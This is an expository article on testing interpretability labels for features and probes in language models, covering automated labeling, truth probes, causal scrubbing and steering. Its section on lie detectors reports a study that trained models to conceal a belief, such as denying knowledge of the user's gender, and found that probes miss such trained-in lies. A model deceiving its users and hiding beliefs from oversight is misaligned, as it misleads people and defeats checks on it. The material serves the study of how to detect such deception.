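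Han and colleagues revise labels by experiment. GPT-5 reads ten top-activating examples and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, is given the actual activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries another text. The study compares the resulting labels with those GPT-5 writes using Neuronpedia's method, for ten features in each of four layers of three models. The table averages the four layers. "Generation" measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature, and "prediction" measures how well the label predicts activations on new text.

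| Model | Generation: Neuronpedia | Generation: revised | Prediction: Neuronpedia | Prediction: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The gains in generation are large, but the procedure accepts an explanation when texts written to fit it activate the feature, which is much the same thing the generation score measures. The gains in prediction are a more independent test, and they are much smaller. The generation score is also biased toward narrow labels. If a feature fired on all negative contractions, the label "can't" would still score perfectly. A label narrowed after a miss therefore needs a new search for activating texts that it doesn't cover.

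### More than one label for a feature

Narrowing a label can explain misses. False alarms may call for a second label, because a feature can respond to several unrelated things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, developed a method that writes several descriptions for each feature:

1. Take 1,000 excerpts of web text from the top 1 percent of the feature's activations, spread evenly over that range.
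2. Sort them by meaning into five clusters.
3. Show the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and ask what they have in common.

The method always produces five descriptions, even for a feature with one meaning. The descriptions of such a feature should be similar, so the researchers use their average similarity to estimate how many different things a feature responds to. OpenAI's earlier labeling project had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but this method gave it descriptions about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before nouns.

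To check the descriptions, the researchers generated texts to fit each one and calculated an AUROC for how well the neuron's activation separated them from ordinary text. They repeated this with descriptions of randomly grouped sentences and with descriptions borrowed from other neurons:

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
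| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The descriptions contain real information, but the best-of-five score overstates their quality. Borrowed descriptions also reach 0.65 under best-of-five scoring, so 0.85 should be compared with about 0.65 rather than 0.5. The average PRISM description is only moderately good, which suggests that some of the five describe patterns that have little effect on the neuron.

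Extra descriptions also make a label harder to refute. If a feature is labeled "diseases, or prisons, or the weather", an activation that doesn't fit one topic may fit another. The label should therefore have to pass a set of tests for each topic, including whether the feature fires reliably on it. Like other methods that start from activating texts, PRISM can't reveal which texts fit the label but fail to activate the feature.

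Improvements in labeling may also be reaching a limit. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents* compares a labeling agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labeling software, and with interpretability researchers who could try their own prompts and steer the model. The agent scored 82 percent, Delphi 84 percent and the researchers 58 percent. The post treats this as weak evidence that the features are the limiting factor, because of splitting, absorption and multiple meanings. Alternatively, the scoring may favor explanations written by language models. But some features clearly have no good short label. An accurate label for feature 6510 would have to read "starts with S, except 'short'", followed by any other words the SAE has absorbed.

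## When a feature passes every test, what has been shown?

Passing every test shows that a feature's label fits better than the rival labels those tests could exclude. Other labels may also fit the results, and the model may not use the feature at all. Changing the input can narrow down what a feature responds to, but finding out what the model does with the feature requires intervening on the feature itself.

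### Rivals to "true statement"

Suppose a probe labeled "true statement" passes one test after another. The table lists four other things it might be tracking.

| What the probe may track instead | Tests it would survive | Test that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The things named belong together | rewording, translation, new topics | negation |
| Most people believe the statement | rewording, translation, new topics, negation | common misconceptions |
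| The statement is true and easy to check online | rewording, translation, new topics, negation, common misconceptions | obscure facts that the model knows |
| Scientists accept the statement | rewording, translation, new topics, negation, common misconceptions, obscure facts | statements that scientists wrongly accept |

Each extra test rules out another rival interpretation, but nobody can run the test that would separate truth from general acceptance, because nobody knows which accepted statements are wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this problem is general. A fair test needs settled, unambiguous facts, and many other properties coincide with truth on such facts. "Humans have free will" is too unsettled to include in the test set, though people would like to use a truth probe to assess claims of this kind.

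A finite test can't rule out every other interpretation of a feature. Any ten statements outside the test set can be answered yes or no in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, only one of which is right for all ten. At least 1,024 properties therefore agree with truth on every tested statement. Most are absurd, such as "true, except about rivers in Portugal", and nobody expects a network to learn them, though Chanin and colleagues did find a feature that fired on words starting with S, except "short".

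Random sampling gives a firmer guarantee. If a probe were wrong about more than 1 percent of a large collection of statements, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting all 300 statements in a random sample right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The guarantee covers only that collection, so a perfect score on textbook facts can't be used to estimate the error rate on rumors.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, discusses properties that go together in the training data. If nobody can change the information about one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents. This may be true of a city's country and language, which were hard to separate in the RAVEL benchmark.

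### What would make a feature a representation?

Harding, a philosopher, sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property.

The first is information, which means that a probe can recover the property from the activations on new inputs.

The second claim is that the model uses the information about the property. To test this, a researcher removes that information, leaves other information alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. After "The man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If it uses a representation of singular and plural, removing that information should move the two toward 50 percent each. If the model switches to "was", the intervention has disturbed something else.

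The third is the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding imagines BERT wrongly rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the mark to "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If a "noun" feature stayed off on "waltzes", an input test would count that as a miss. But if turning the feature on also corrected BERT's answer, the miss would support the label, because the mistake would be BERT's.

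Not everyone accepts the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, so it needn't be a condition for diagnosing representations. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for representations of truth, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

They propose four standards of their own for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy corresponds closely to Harding's criterion of information. The table shows what a researcher can test by changing the input.

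| Standard | What it requires | Can input changes test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | The feature is right where the answer is known | Yes |
| Coherence | Rewordings get the same score, negations the opposite one, and the score for "A and B" fits the scores for A and B | Yes, even where nobody knows the answer |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the activations works for cities, numbers and people | Yes, by changing the topic |
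| Misrepresentation | The feature's errors explain the model's errors | Partly, because they can find the errors but can't correct them inside the model |
| Use | The model relies on the feature to produce its output | No |

None of these standards is enough alone. Coherence, for example, doesn't isolate truth, as Farquhar and colleagues proved.

It is harder to test whether a model uses a feature for truth than whether it uses one for grammar. If someone edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". A belief has no single effect to test for, because its effect depends on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a prompt in which it is raining and the model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" should make it recommend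 the newspaper. But a model trying to deceive the user would use the same information about umbrellas and give a different answer.

### Swapping activations inside the model

Two methods test whether the model uses a feature by applying the logic of input tests inside the model. Both start from a hypothesis about which inputs a component treats as equivalent.

Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this with a toy network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, the network answers "yes" if either number is, and the third number doesn't matter.

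On the input (5, 0, 7), the network answers "yes" because 5 is greater than 3. Now a researcher copies A's activation from another run:

- From (8, 0, 4), the answer should stay "yes", because 8 is also greater than 3.
- From (1, 6, 2), the answer should become "no". The network should act as if the first number were 1, and the second is still 0.

The second prediction is the more striking one, because the network answers "yes" to both original inputs. Only the combination should produce "no".

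These swaps are interchange interventions, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used to test whether a language model follows a proposed algorithm. The swaps of city names in RAVEL were also interchange interventions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) scores a hypothesis by the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted output.

Causal scrubbing is an invariance test on activations instead of sentences, so it uses only swaps that should change nothing. It replaces each important activation with one from an input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and each unimportant activation with one from a random input. It makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

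Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. A fairly general hypothesis about two parts of the network preserved 88 percent of the network's performance, and a more detailed one preserved 72 percent. For a small language model that continues repeated patterns in text, the standard explanation preserved only 35 percent, but several additions raised this to 86 percent. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later wrote that such results led the group to stop working on interpretability. He now thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

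Rival labels can pass these tests too. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish them. Harding points out that copying an activation from (1, 6, 2) tests the hypothesis only if the network represented that input correctly.

### Features that are easy to read but have little influence

A probe can read information that no longer affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' activations changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them.

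Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in a truth probe. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers to questions about factual statements, and broke the probe's direction down into SAE features. They ranked the features once by how closely each pointed along the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

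Removing features on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The first figure is expected, because the researchers selected those features partly for their influence. When they chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12 percent compared with 8.5 percent.

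Part of the gap arose because the probe-based ranking of features left out how strongly each feature fires. Including this raised the share of changed answers from 6 to 18 percent. So the model makes some use of what the probe detects, but the probe's direction is a poor guide to which features matter.

A feature can also need one label for what activates it and another for what it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the words that activate a feature with the words it makes more likely. Feature 9508, in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model, activates on "primary". Amplifying it slightly had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Feature 8827, in a later layer, made the model write fluently about hair, but none of the words that activated it most were words for hair. The label "hair" would therefore fail an input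 test even though it describes the feature's effect well.

In a random sample of features from two Gemma models, those in the first half of the layers mostly matched the words that activated them, while those in the last third mostly matched the words they promoted. Few features scored high on both.

### Do better labels mean better control?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability in the usual way, by how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from its label. To score steering, they amplified features while the model responded to instructions, and a language model judged whether each answer expressed the feature's concept, followed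 the instruction and read fluently.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs of SAEs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs.

Many features hardly affect the output, and including them might have hidden a stronger relationship. The researchers therefore selected features that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its next word. Average steering scores roughly doubled, but τ fell to 0.08, which means the two measures ordered 54 percent of pairs the same way. That τ is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

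The confidence interval for that figure runs from −0.06 to 0.22, so there may still be a weak relationship. More importantly, the study compares whole SAEs, so it can't show that a particular feature with a good label steers badly. Its interpretability score measures how predictably features fire on ordinary text, not whether they pass tests like translation or negation. The study is still good evidence that developers shouldn't choose an SAE for steering by how interpretable its features are.

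### Lie detectors that passed an easier test

Lie detectors show that a method can do well on one kind of test and fail on a related one. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. They first tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions after one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. The detectors did well and tended to do better on more capable models.

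The researchers then trained 13 models to hold and conceal a belief. One of them believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine "contente", but it denies knowing the user's gender if asked directly. To verify the belief, they discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of it. They also checked some of the models on new kinds of question, because a model might have learned to repeat the denial without believing anything different. They found little evidence of such beliefs in most earlier models of this type, which makes earlier test results hard to interpret.

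The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

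A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies, partly because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief.

The researchers trained new detectors for each model, so the drop didn't come from reusing an old detector on a changed model. Some of the drop came from the thresholds. The first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers.

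Training the lie into the model, too, is only part of the explanation. When the researchers used a prompt to produce the same lies about the user's gender, the first probe and the classifier still scored near chance, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it was trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, so training probably did cause its drop.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95 percent confidence, though the detectors might be useful alongside other methods. They also acknowledge that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that someone could detect in another way.

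### Why input tests should come first

Input tests are still worth running because each needs only a changed sentence and one more run of the model, and they can save a researcher from more laborious work. The tester doesn't need a theory of how the model works, and coherence tests don't even require the right answers. Ma and colleagues used changed inputs alone to reject all 248 candidate "reasoning" features that they examined closely.

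A label that describes what a feature responds to has to pass tests that change the input in known ways, whatever the result of an intervention. Someone who had only intervened on Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text might have thought it represented truth, but testing it on negated statements would have revealed the mistake. For a label that describes a feature's effect, like "hair" for feature 8827, the intervention has to come first.

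Another practical test of interpretability tools is whether they help predict how a change to the input will affect the model's answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict the effects of edits to its prompts. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.
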